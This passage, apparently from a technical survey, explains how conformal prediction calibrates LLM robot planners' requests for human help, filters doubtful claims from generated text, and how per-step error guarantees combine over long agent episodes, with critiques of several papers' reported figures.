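Asking for help raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76%. The paper says that KnowNo achieved its target "precisely", but with 50 trials the result has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so a match this close is partly luck. The arm failed to pick up or place an item only once in KnowNo's trials, which is why plan success and task success are so close here, unlike in the kitchen.

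KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and completed only four of the 50 trials without asking anything. These figures are consistent, since if each of three placements led to a question with probability 0.58, independently of the others, about 93% of trials would include at least one. Even in episodes this short, a moderate help rate per step means that someone has to be available in nearly every episode.

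### Longer plans

An episode's score is the maximum of its step scores, so adding steps can raise it but never lower it. The threshold rises with the episode scores, which makes the prediction sets larger.

How much larger the threshold must be for a whole plan than for a single step depends on how the difficult steps are distributed across episodes. If step scores were independent and identically distributed, covering 90% of whole episodes of T steps would require covering a fraction 0.9^(1/T) of single steps. That is 96.5% for three steps, 99.0% for ten and 99.8% for fifty. At the other extreme, if some episodes were hard throughout and the rest easy throughout, the maximum step score in an episode would barely grow with T, and a fifty-step plan would need about the same threshold as a single step.

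Rare but severe errors hurt whole-plan calibration the most. Suppose the planner gives the correct action almost no probability at one step in a hundred. If these errors are independent, about 3% of three-step episodes would contain one, well below the 10% error rate that α = 0.1 allows. But more than 10% of eleven-step episodes would contain one. The threshold would then be close to 1, so nearly every option would enter every set, and the robot would ask a person for help even at steps where it was almost certain. The guarantee would still hold, but only because the person was making all the decisions.

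When episodes vary in length, a single threshold gives the right coverage on average, but coverage tends to be higher than needed for short episodes and too low for long ones. If the length is known beforehand, separate thresholds for short and long tasks would help, provided there are enough calibration episodes of each kind.

### Splitting a mission into sub-tasks

Giving the language model easier decisions is one way to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) do this in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* by leaving the order of sub-tasks to a conventional planning program. Their system, HERACLEs, takes missions written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". A mission might be to deliver a bottle of water to the kitchen table and only then a Coke to the office desk. The order is written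 in logic, and each delivery is described in ordinary English.

The planning program picks the next sub-task, and the language model chooses actions for it one at a time. A calibration example is still a whole mission, scored by its worst step. If the prediction set for a step contains several actions, the robot first requests a different sub-task from the planning program, and it asks a person for help only if no other sub-task is available. The robot is guaranteed to complete at least a fraction 1−α of missions, on average over calibration sets. This guarantee requires the same assumptions as KnowNo's, plus a planning program that always finds a solution if one exists.

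The test used 111 missions, 71 of which had four to six sub-tasks with up to seven actions each. KnowNo received the same missions translated into plain English.

| Model | Target | HERACLEs: success | HERACLEs: help rate | KnowNo: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13B | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8B | 90% | 91.0% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8B | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

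The difference in help rates is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because somebody had already done part of HERACLEs' planning by writing the mission in formal logic. Asking for help also didn't always improve its results much. With Llama 3-8B, HERACLEs planned 89.7% of missions correctly without help, and a help rate of 20% raised that by little more than one percentage point.

Another experiment measured how splitting up the mission affects the help rate. The robot had to deliver four objects in any order, with Llama 2-13B as the model and a target of 90%. The help rate was 10% when each delivery was its own sub-task, 35% when two deliveries were merged into one sub-task, 50% when three were merged, and 85% when all four were. The rate probably rose because the model was less sure of the right action when it had to plan several deliveries at once, and because the planning program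 had fewer alternatives to offer. Taking the maximum over a longer plan doesn't explain the increase, since the mission stayed the same.

### Teams of robots

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) extend the method to teams in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*. In their system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions in turn, and each sees the choices made before its own. A mission with N robots and H rounds becomes a single sequence of N × H decisions, with one score and one threshold. The guarantee again applies to whole missions, so the team completes at least a fraction 1−α of them if the robots execute their plans without error.

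The alternative is to treat the team as a single robot that performs several actions at once. With 28 possible actions and 15 robots, that would mean choosing among about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. For a team of two and a target of 90%, the joint approach had a help rate of 88% with Llama 2-7B, compared with 29% for S-ATLAS. With Llama 3-8B, the rates were 30% and 8%.

On 110 missions with up to 15 robots, S-ATLAS with GPT-3.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time at a target of 90%, and 96.6% of the time at a target of 95%. It asked for help with 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. A mission contains many decisions, so it is more likely than a single decision to include a question. For example, three robots acting for ten rounds make 30 decisions. At 4.4% per decision, about three in four such missions would include at least one question, if questions arose independently.

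S-ATLAS has an optional feature that may weaken its guarantee. When a robot is unsure, the team can change the order in which the robots choose and try again, calling a person only after a fixed number of attempts. Wang and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the calibration sequences can also use different orders. But the system keeps trying orders until every prediction set contains a single action, so the final order isn't random, and calibration includes no such selection. The first order might give a set with the right action and a wrong one, and the next might give a set with only the wrong one. HERACLEs raises a similar concern when it switches sub-tasks because a set is too large. The S-ATLAS success rates above come from runs without reordering, so they don't show whether it weakens the guarantee.

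### Translating instructions into logic

With HERACLEs, someone has to write the missions in temporal logic. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates them from English and calibrates the translation. A language model builds the formula step by step, each time adding either an operator, such as "eventually", or a basic statement, such as "the robot picks up box 1". An episode here is one complete translation, and the guarantee is that the finished formula matches the instruction with probability at least 1−α. A conventional planner then turns the formula into actions.

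The system uses two models, GPT-4o as the main one and DeepSeek v3 as a helper. It asks a model the same question ten times, merges answers that mean the same thing, and uses the frequency of each answer as its confidence, so it doesn't need token probabilities. An episode's score is one minus the lowest frequency of the correct answer across all steps and both models.

If GPT-4o's set contains one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it keeps only the answers that are also in DeepSeek's set and, if more than one remains, asks a person for help. This narrowing doesn't reduce coverage, because when the episode's score is at or below the threshold, both models' sets contain the correct answer at every step.

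Sundarsingh and colleagues ran ten rounds, each with 200 calibration and 20 test translations. The table compares the full system with a version that has no helper model.

| Target | Success, with helper | Formulas needing a person | Success, no helper | Formulas needing a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

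The helper removed most of the questions at every target. The success rates are close to their targets, and the small shortfalls are well within what chance would produce with about 200 test translations per row. In the same table, the need for human help is much larger when counted by formula than by step. At the 99% target without the helper, a person had to answer questions at only 7.4% of steps but had to step in for 36.5% of formulas.

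Sequence-level calibration is also easier for translation than for acting in a kitchen, because the prompts depend on the instruction and the earlier answers, but not on how the physical world responds. An incorrect formula can still make the robot do the wrong thing, although a person could check the formula before the robot moves.

### Software pipelines

The same technique works for programs that pass data through several models in a row. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies it to a pipeline that finds names in a text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it a type, such as person or organisation. Each example's score is its highest nonconformity score across the three stages, and one threshold applies to all of them. The theorem guarantees that all stages are covered together with probability at least 1−α. Its proof uses the argument of Claim 1 and then applies ordinary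 conformal prediction.

Calibration is simpler in one respect than for KnowNo, because it doesn't require a hypothetical reference episode in which every earlier step was correct. The program runs each calibration example through the pipeline as it will be used, so later stages receive the real output of earlier ones, including any mistakes.

Kotte reports that PASC achieved 96.4% joint coverage on news text with a 90% target. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% gave 86.5%, and dividing the error rate equally among the stages gave 93.4%. But at an 80% target, PASC covered only 76.6% of examples, while dividing the error rate gave 88.7%.

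Kotte attributes the 76.6% coverage at the 80% target to the single threshold, which the paper describes as most useful at moderate error rates. The threshold doesn't explain the shortfall, because the theorem holds at every error rate. Tied scores can't explain it either, since ties only raise coverage. With 500 test examples, the result is nearly two standard deviations below the target, so the shortfall could be due to chance, or the calibration and test examples may not have been exchangeable.

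The way the paper defines its scores raises a more basic problem. The first-stage score depends on the probability of the tag the model predicted, not the correct tag, and the second-stage score depends on the model's top-ranked entry. An example therefore counts as covered when the pipeline is confident enough at every stage, whether or not its output is right. The 96.4% would then be the share of examples on which the pipeline was confident, not the share for which the sets contained the correct answer.

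## How does claim filtering bound the errors in generated text?

Conformal factuality, a method by Mohri and Hashimoto, deletes doubtful claims from a model's text so that, with a chosen probability, no false claim remains. It filters a single text because a model writing a biography or solving a maths problem could produce far too many texts to list, whereas a planner with five options can offer several of them and let a person choose.

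### From claims to a threshold

1. Split each text into short claims that a reader could check one at a time.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Unlike a nonconformity score, a higher value here means the claim is more likely to be true.
3. Label every claim in the n calibration texts as true or false. For each text, find the lowest threshold above which no false claim survives. This safe threshold equals the score of the text's highest-scoring false claim.
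4. Sort the n safe thresholds from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
5. In a new text, delete every claim that doesn't score above this value, and merge the rest into prose.

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the texts, split them into claims and merge the claims that remained after filtering. For their most effective scoring method, they asked GPT-4 the same question five more times. A claim gained a point for each new answer that supported it and lost a point for each that contradicted it.

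Suppose a model writes a short biography of Percy Spencer, the inventor of the microwave oven. The scores are invented.

| Claim | Score | True? | Kept at a threshold of 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer was an American engineer | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| Spencer worked at Raytheon | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Spencer invented the microwave oven | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| Spencer was born in Boston | 0.62 | no | no |
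| Spencer never finished grammar school | 0.40 | yes | no |

If this were a calibration text, its safe threshold would be 0.62, the score of its only false claim. Suppose instead that it is a new, unchecked text. The engineer has 99 calibration texts and α = 0.1, so the filter uses the 90th smallest safe threshold, which is 0.80. It keeps the first three claims and deletes the false birthplace, but also deletes the true claim about Spencer's schooling. With a threshold of 0.50, the false birthplace would have stayed in.

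The proof is the one for split conformal prediction, with safe thresholds in place of nonconformity scores. The new text also has a safe threshold, although nobody knows it, and with probability at least 1−α it is no higher than the calibrated one. In that case every false claim scores too low to survive. Therefore

P(at least one false claim remains in the text) ≤ α.

This bound applies to the whole text, not to each claim separately. If each of five surviving claims were true with probability 90%, independently of the others, only 59% of texts would be free of errors, so a 90% bound on whole texts is stricter in that respect than a 90% bound on each claim. But it does not limit how many false claims a text contains when it has any. Suppose 90 filtered texts have one true claim each and ten have 20 false claims each. Then 90% of the texts are free of errors, which meets the target, yet 200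 of the 290 surviving claims are false. The bound also covers only one text, while an agent may write many in an episode.

### Why correctness is a kind of coverage

The user receives a single text, so it isn't obvious where the prediction set is. Mohri and Hashimoto define it using entailment. Statement A entails statement B if B must be true whenever A is. For any text y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail y, and let y* be a correct reference answer. Then

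y is correct ⟺ y* entails y ⟺ y* ∈ E(y).

For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The sentence "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is correct because the set of statements that entail it includes this full answer. The set for "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville" is smaller because fewer birthplaces would make that sentence true. Deleting a detail enlarges the set, just as raising KnowNo's threshold includes more options. An empty text makes no claim, so its set contains every statement.

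People only need to label each claim once, without writing these sets down, provided that the merged text is correct exactly when all the surviving claims are. This requires the merging step to preserve the claims without adding anything, and GPT-4 didn't always do this cleanly. In one biography, the filter deleted the claim that an Indian high jumper had polio as a child, but the merged text still said that he began training "despite his condition".

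Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets. The results are from early 2024 and apply to GPT-4 as it was then.

| Dataset | Texts with no false claim, before | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 30% | 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions (search queries) | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% | 95% | about a tenth for the first 15 points of improvement |

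They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The share of correct texts was close to the target on average, but it varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which is a lot for someone who will calibrate only once.

### Guarantees for groups of prompts

A single threshold can work well on average but badly for some topics. Language models know more about famous people than obscure ones, so a filter may leave too many errors in the biographies of obscure people and delete too much from those of famous ones. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) addresses this by letting the threshold depend on features of the prompt and the response.

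They set the threshold by quantile regression, which fits a function meant to lie above a fraction 1−α of the safe thresholds. If the function can move up or down separately for each group of prompts, the best fit has about a fraction α of the safe thresholds above it within every group. Otherwise, shifting it for that group would improve the fit. The regression includes the new text, with trial values in place of its unknown safe threshold. By exchangeability, that threshold is no more likely to lie above the function than the threshold of any other text in its group. The error rate is then α for every group the engineer specifies. The groups may overlap, which isn't possible when each group has its own calibration set.

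Cherian and colleagues tested this on short biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia, grouped by how often readers viewed each person's page. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the page's popularity. The fitted threshold held the error rate on target in every group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. However, they used a looser target than Mohri and Hashimoto, counting a text as a success if it had up to three false claims, because the confidence scores predicted truth poorly on these biographies.

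Even a well-fitted threshold may delete most of a text. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a filter with a 90% target removed nearly all of the answer, while one with a 63% target kept almost all of it. They therefore let the error rate vary between prompts as well. They use one part of the data to learn the error rate at which the filter keeps at least 70% of the claims for a given kind of prompt, and the rest to calibrate the filter. Each answer then comes with its own probability of containing no false claim.

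These probabilities are calibrated, so among answers to similar prompts that the system labels as 70% to 80% likely to be free of errors, between 70% and 80% contain none. On a collection of medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. Cherian and colleagues also trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones. With the target fixed at 90%, the new score raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

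Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* that a varying error rate is unsuitable for medicine or law, where users need a fixed guarantee. This criticism is fair if a program acts on the answer automatically, but a doctor who sees "63%" next to an answer can at least decide to check it.

Noh and colleagues keep α fixed, calibrate a separate threshold for each group and change how the filter scores a text. The filter ranks claims from most to least likely, multiplies their probabilities together one at a time, and keeps claims until the product falls below the threshold. In the Spencer biography, the running product is 0.97, 0.87, 0.74, 0.46 and 0.18, so a threshold of 0.70 would keep three claims. Using the product accounts for the number of claims. Thirty claims with a probability of 0.85 each would all pass an ordinary threshold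 of 0.80, but if they were independent, the chance that all 30 are true would be less than 1%. The coverage guarantee doesn't require independence, because calibration corrects for errors in the product. The method combines probabilities from several language models, and in their experiments it kept substantially more claims than earlier filters at the same target.

### When one step rests on another

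All of these filters judge claims one by one. This works for biographies, where a person's birthplace and employer are separate facts, but not for reasoning. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give the example of a problem about points on a straight line with two unknown coordinates, p and q. The model's solution starts like this:

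1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p−2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p−2).
4. Therefore p = 8.

Steps 5 and 6 use the slope from step 1 to set up an equation for q. The model makes an arithmetic mistake in solving it, so its values for q and p + q are wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deletes these incorrect values, but it also deletes step 2. Everything left is true, so the text counts as a success, even though step 3 now sets "these" equal when the reader has seen only one of them.

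Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, coherent factuality. A sequence of claims meets it if each claim can be deduced from the earlier claims, the question and agreed background knowledge. In the shortened solution, step 3 fails because nothing before it supports the second expression for the slope.

They ask GPT-4o to draw a dependency graph of the claims. Each claim is a node, and an arrow runs from each claim to any claim it supports. A claim's ancestors are the claims that support it, directly or through other claims.

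1. Give each claim a risk score, where higher means more likely to be wrong. One version averages a claim's own risk with the median risk of the claims that rest on it.
2. For each possible threshold, keep the claims at or below it, then remove any claim that has lost an ancestor. This gives a series of partial solutions, from the empty one to the full one.
3. In each calibration example, find the lowest threshold at which the partial solution stops being coherently factual.
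4. Use these values to calibrate a threshold in the usual way, and apply it to new solutions.

In the slope example, deleting step 2 would also remove steps 3 and 4. Steps 5 and 6 depend on step 1, so they could stay.

The remaining solution is coherently factual with probability at least 1−α. This holds even if the graph is poor, because calibration is based on whether the partial solutions that the graph produces are coherent. A bad graph produces more incoherent ones, so the threshold becomes stricter. An accurate graph is needed only for the upper bound on coverage, which ensures that the filter doesn't remove too many claims. This argument assumes that people judge whole partial solutions. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a form of labelling that takes less work, in which people judge each claim on the assumption that its ancestors are true. With these claim-by-claim labels, a missing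 arrow can cause an incoherent solution to be labelled coherent. On MATH, calibrating with them still achieved the target coverage when people judged the whole solutions. On FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems with only claim-by-claim labels, coverage differed somewhat from the target.

On MATH, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping about 80% of claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90%. A simpler method is to run Mohri and Hashimoto's filter first and then delete any remaining claims that depended on the removed ones. This also gives coherent solutions, but the extra deletions come after calibration, so it overshoots the factuality target and keeps fewer claims for the same target.

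Coherent solutions were also more useful as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to complete them. The table shows how often the model was wrong.

| Filter's target | Original answer | After separate filtering | After coherent filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 28% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 85% | 28% | 18.8% | 14% |

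The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the problems came from Mohri and Hashimoto's small MATH collection. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for solutions with many claims, which limits the method on long tasks. For biographies, it produced nonsensical graphs containing loops, since the facts of a life don't follow from one another.

### Stopping before the first error

A filter that runs after the model has finished can't stop an early mistake from causing errors in the steps that depend on it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, instead score the partial solution each time the model adds to it. When the score crosses a calibrated threshold, their system, ITCR, stops the model and returns the last version that passed.

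To calibrate the threshold, they find the first false claim in each solution that contains one. They then set the threshold so that only a fraction α of the partial solutions ending at those claims would pass. This is enough only if the score never falls as the solution grows. Otherwise, a solution could fail at one step and pass at the next, leaving no clear point at which to stop.

The score comes from a small neural network trained to recognise partial solutions that contain errors, and it can fall as claims are added. Wang and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty for every claim. A large enough penalty ensures that the total never falls, but finding the required size would mean checking every possible input and solution. They instead estimate it from the calibration data, where the total stopped falling once the penalty was large enough. The theorem still assumes that the total never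 falls in new cases.

The table shows results for a 90% target, alongside those of a simpler version that uses the risk of the most doubtful claim instead of the network's output.

| Dataset | ITCR: no false claim | ITCR: claims kept | Simpler version: no false claim | Simpler version: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 90.8% | 34.8% | 94.2% | 35.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.1% | 26.9% | 94.9% | 25.1% |
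| General-knowledge questions | 89.9% | 25.3% | 91.1% | 18.4% |

Coverage is on target, but only a quarter to a third of the claims remain. This may be partly because stopping early discards everything after the first doubtful point, whereas a filter that runs afterwards can remove one faulty branch and keep the others. The trained network clearly helped on general-knowledge questions, but on MATH the simpler version did slightly better on both measures.

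Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee, that the text keeps every true claim with probability at least 1−α. This avoids cutting solutions too short but does not bound the chance that a false claim remains.

In another experiment, the model could rethink its solution when the check flagged a problem. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, ITCR corrected 43% of the answers that were originally wrong and spoiled 16% of those that were right. Filtering afterwards corrected 12% and spoiled 70%. Across three models and two datasets, the share corrected minus the share spoiled averaged 18.77 percentage points for ITCR. This difference doesn't measure a change in accuracy, because the two shares refer to different groups of answers, although the paper's introduction calls it an average improvement in reasoning accuracy of 18.77%. If three quarters of the original answers were right, the Llama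 figures would mean that accuracy fell by between 1 and 2 points. ITCR spoiled far fewer right answers than filtering afterwards, but these figures don't establish that it made the models more accurate.

### Changed models and planted errors

The guarantee assumes that new texts are exchangeable with the calibration texts, so a change of model, prompt or topic can break it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on models that are given a reference text when they answer. They calibrated filters for small open models on either 50 examples from the same model or Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 examples. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of texts without false claims often fell below the target, most clearly on maths problems. Some scores seemed to withstand the change for Qwen3-4B, but not for Llama-3.2-3B. An engineer who switches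 models therefore needs a new calibration set.

Chen and colleagues then replaced some true claims in the test texts with plausible false ones written by another model. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of planted errors rose from 10% to 50%. On maths problems, it fell quickly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number is enough to make a convincing false step.

Planting errors in the calibration texts at the same rate restored the guarantee. But the engineer would have to know the rate beforehand, and with too few planted errors, factuality stayed below the target. Even with the right rate, the filter removed every claim from many more texts, because the scores didn't separate the planted claims from the true ones.

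### Is an empty text a success?

A filter can satisfy the guarantee by deleting every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter did this to the biography of a Colombian athlete, leaving only a suggestion to use a search engine. Wang and colleagues tested Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter on general-knowledge questions. It kept 17% of claims on average and left a substantial share of the answers with no claims.

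Empty texts also make the success rate look better than it is. Suppose a filter empties 40 of 100 texts and leaves a false claim in ten of the others. It meets a 90% target, but one in six of the non-empty texts contains an error. KnowNo's solo actions had the same problem. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many texts keep at least one claim, how many of those are free of errors, and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

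Defenders of the method can reply that the guarantee still holds and that better scores make it more useful. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) filter image descriptions in *IntroConformal*. When they scored claims with CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, the filter emptied 57% of the descriptions written by the model LLaVA-1.5. When they instead asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each claim was true and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score, the figure fell to 25%. But on a harder set of images of birds, cars and dogs, the same change raised the share emptied from 61% to 78%.

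Another option is to calibrate the distribution from which the system draws its texts, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) does, instead of cutting the texts down afterwards. An empty text can also be useful, but only if the system treats it as a request for help, as KnowNo does with an uncertain plan, and somebody is available to answer.

### Who decides what is true?

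Conformal factuality bounds the chance that the filtered text still contains a claim the labeller would call false. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the theorem holds for any labeller, including an automated fact checker. If the labels are wrong, the bound still applies to claims the labeller would call false, but these may not be the claims that are actually false. Even perfect labels record only whether a claim is true, and a true claim can still lead an agent to do something harmful.

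Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their texts by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from paid crowd workers. Larger studies mostly use models to label claims. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare medical claims with reference answers, some of which a language model had written. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well a reference supports each claim, for example with a model trained to recognise entailment, and counts the claim as correct if the score reaches a fixed cutoff.

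Chen and colleagues compared labels from their labelling model, gpt-5-nano, with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model's labels matched the two students' labels on 76.5% and 77% of claims, while the students' labels matched each other on 73%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model judges claims as well as a person does. The students' disagreement also suggests that "no false claim" is a vague target. If disagreements were independent and just as common among claims that survive filtering, two people would disagree about at least one claim in 61% of texts with three claims.

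The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes are random. Atabuzzaman and colleagues randomly flipped some of their calibration labels and measured the results against the original labels. Their guarantee bounds the expected share of false claims in a description, not the chance that any false claims remain. An empty description counts as having no false claims.

| Labels flipped | Average share of false claims | Descriptions emptied |
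|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77.1% |

Random labeling mistakes made the filter safer but much less useful. When a true claim with a high score is labeled "false", calibration treats it as a confident error and raises the threshold, so the filter removes more claims.

Mistakes in one direction are more dangerous. If the labeller accepts a certain kind of plausible falsehood, these claims never count against the filter, and the threshold comes out too low. This is a particular risk when the labelling model has learned the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the text. The damage has a simple limit:

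P(a false claim remains) ≤ α + η,

where η is the probability that the filtered text contains a false claim that the labeller would accept as true. This is because any false claim that remains is either one the labeller would reject, which happens in at most a fraction α of texts, or one the labeller would accept. Calibration gives no information about η. An engineer can estimate it by having people check a random sample of filtered texts, but that check also measures the true error rate directly. When a model has supplied the calibration labels, a modest sample checked by hand may therefore be better evidence than the conformal bound.

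## Do per-step guarantees add up over a long episode?

Sequence-level calibration needs labelled recordings of whole episodes, which an engineer may not have. For example, a web agent might combine a planner, a search tool and a form filler from three companies, each calibrated separately. The engineer then knows how often each step's prediction set misses the correct answer, but wants to know how often an episode contains at least one miss. For now, we assume that every per-step guarantee holds where the agent uses it.

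### One percent, a hundred times

If an episode has 100 steps, each with a miscoverage of exactly 1%, it contains 100 × 0.01 = 1 miss on average, because averages add regardless of how the misses depend on each other. But the chance of at least one miss depends on how much the misses cluster in the same episodes.

| How the misses fall | Episodes with at least one miss | Average misses in those episodes |
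|---|---|---|
| All in the same episodes | 1% | 100 |
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| Never two in one episode | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, one episode in a hundred has a miss at every step and the other 99 have none. In the last row, every episode has exactly one miss. The figure for independent misses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. All three patterns satisfy the same 100 guarantees, so an engineer who knows only the per-step rates can't tell which pattern applies.

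The one bound that holds for every pattern is the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the chances at each step:

P(at least one miss) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T.

To keep the episode's error rate at 5% over 100 steps, the engineer can allow each step only 0.05%. A conformal threshold is finite only if n + 1 is at least 1/α, so each step's calibration set needs at least 1,999 examples. Sequence-level calibration with the same 5% target needs only 19 episodes. Those episodes contain 1,900 labelled steps, so the two methods would need about the same amount of labelling if one calibration set could serve every step. If each of the 100 steps needs its own set, per-step calibration takes almost 200,000 labels.

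Nineteen episodes is also the minimum. With that few, the threshold is the highest score among them, and about one in seven such calibration sets gives long-run coverage below 90%.

The union bound allows for any dependence between misses, but knowing that they were independent would barely reduce the calibration data needed. Each step could have an error rate of 0.0513% instead of 0.05%, and the minimum calibration set would shrink from 1,999 examples to 1,950. As with whole-plan thresholds, the target could be much looser only if misses tended to fall in the same episodes.

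### When multiplying success rates goes wrong

Multiplying the success rates of an episode's steps, as people often do, can misestimate the episode's reliability even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes two steps, both of which succeed if one flip of a fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is exactly right for each. The product is 1/4, but the agent completes the task half the time. If step one instead succeeds on heads and step two on tails, each step's success rate is still 1/2 and the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes the task.

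There is a product that always works. Let p_t be the probability that step t succeeds, and let r_t be the probability that it succeeds given that every earlier step did. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all steps succeed) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T,

however the steps depend on each other. In the first coin example r₂ is 1, and in the second it is 0. Ordinary conformal prediction controls the p_t, because its guarantee averages over all episodes, including those in which something has already gone wrong.

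An engineer could instead calibrate for the r_t, using fresh episodes for each step and keeping only those with no earlier miss. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves that such conditional guarantees multiply. With 1% miscoverage at each of 100 steps, the chance of a miss would be at most about 63%, compared with the union bound's 100%. But at a 5% target, the gain is as small as it is under independence. Episodes with no earlier miss also become scarce at later steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when all earlier steps have succeeded, only about 135 of 1,000 episodes reach step 20 without an error.

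Lin and colleagues also bound the error from multiplying the wrong rates:

|P(all steps succeed) − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |r₂ − p₂| + … + |r_T − p_T|.

The proof replaces the p's with r's one at a time. The other factors are all probabilities, so each replacement changes the product by at most the difference between the two rates. In both coin examples, the bound is 1/2 and the actual error is 1/4.

Each difference has an exact formula:

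r_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1})/R_{k−1}).

Here R_{k−1} is the probability that the first k−1 steps all succeed, and ρ_k is the correlation between that event and success at step k. The last factor grows as R_{k−1} falls, so a small correlation late in an episode can have a large effect.

The bound is therefore of little use for long episodes. Lin and colleagues work through an example with 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time. Once the correlation reaches about 0.13, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The same formula gives nearly the same correlation limit for 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time.

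### How dependent are the steps of real agents?

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence in two experiments. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (maths) or TriviaQA (trivia), either in one conversation or in separate ones. Errors were almost uncorrelated in three of the four conditions. For maths questions in a shared conversation, the correlation was 0.089, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.159. This is weak evidence of dependence, because it is one positive result in four tests, with no correction for multiple testing. But the questions were unrelated by design, which removed most of the ways one error could cause another.

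The second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by text command. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A built-in expert planner supplied the labels. A step counted as correct if it didn't increase the number of steps the planner still needed to finish the task.

| Experiment | Steps | Product of step rates | Measured share with no error | Gap | Lin and colleagues' bound on the gap |
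|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions, one conversation | 4 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| ALFWorld | 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

Multiplying per-step success rates was too pessimistic in every row, because errors tended to occur in the same episodes. The union bound is even more pessimistic. If every ALFWorld step had the same error rate, the bound on the chance of an error within 20 steps would be about 70%, compared with a measured 38%. At 50 steps, the bound would exceed 100%.

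Some tasks are harder than others, and that alone would make errors cluster. To control for difficulty, Lin and colleagues compared runs of the same game, which the agent played about four times each. The correlation fell from 0.079 to 0.035 but stayed positive. With two stricter definitions of a correct step, it was 0.18 and 0.40. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.27 under both strict definitions, with no clear result under the lenient one. The measured dependence between steps therefore depends partly on what the labeller counts as an error.

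One cause may be that models imitate their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the share of wrong answers in a model's history and measured its accuracy at a fixed later point. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, in addition to the decline from the history's length. Larger models coped better with long histories but were no less affected by their own errors. An agent like this has a lower error rate before its first mistake than it does on average, so multiplying average rates is too pessimistic.

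*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about the tokens of a single text. It notes that error rates fall at some places in a sequence, which is hard to reconcile with errors that compound uniformly. Both papers give good reasons to doubt the 63% in the first table, but neither provides a smaller number that an engineer could guarantee.

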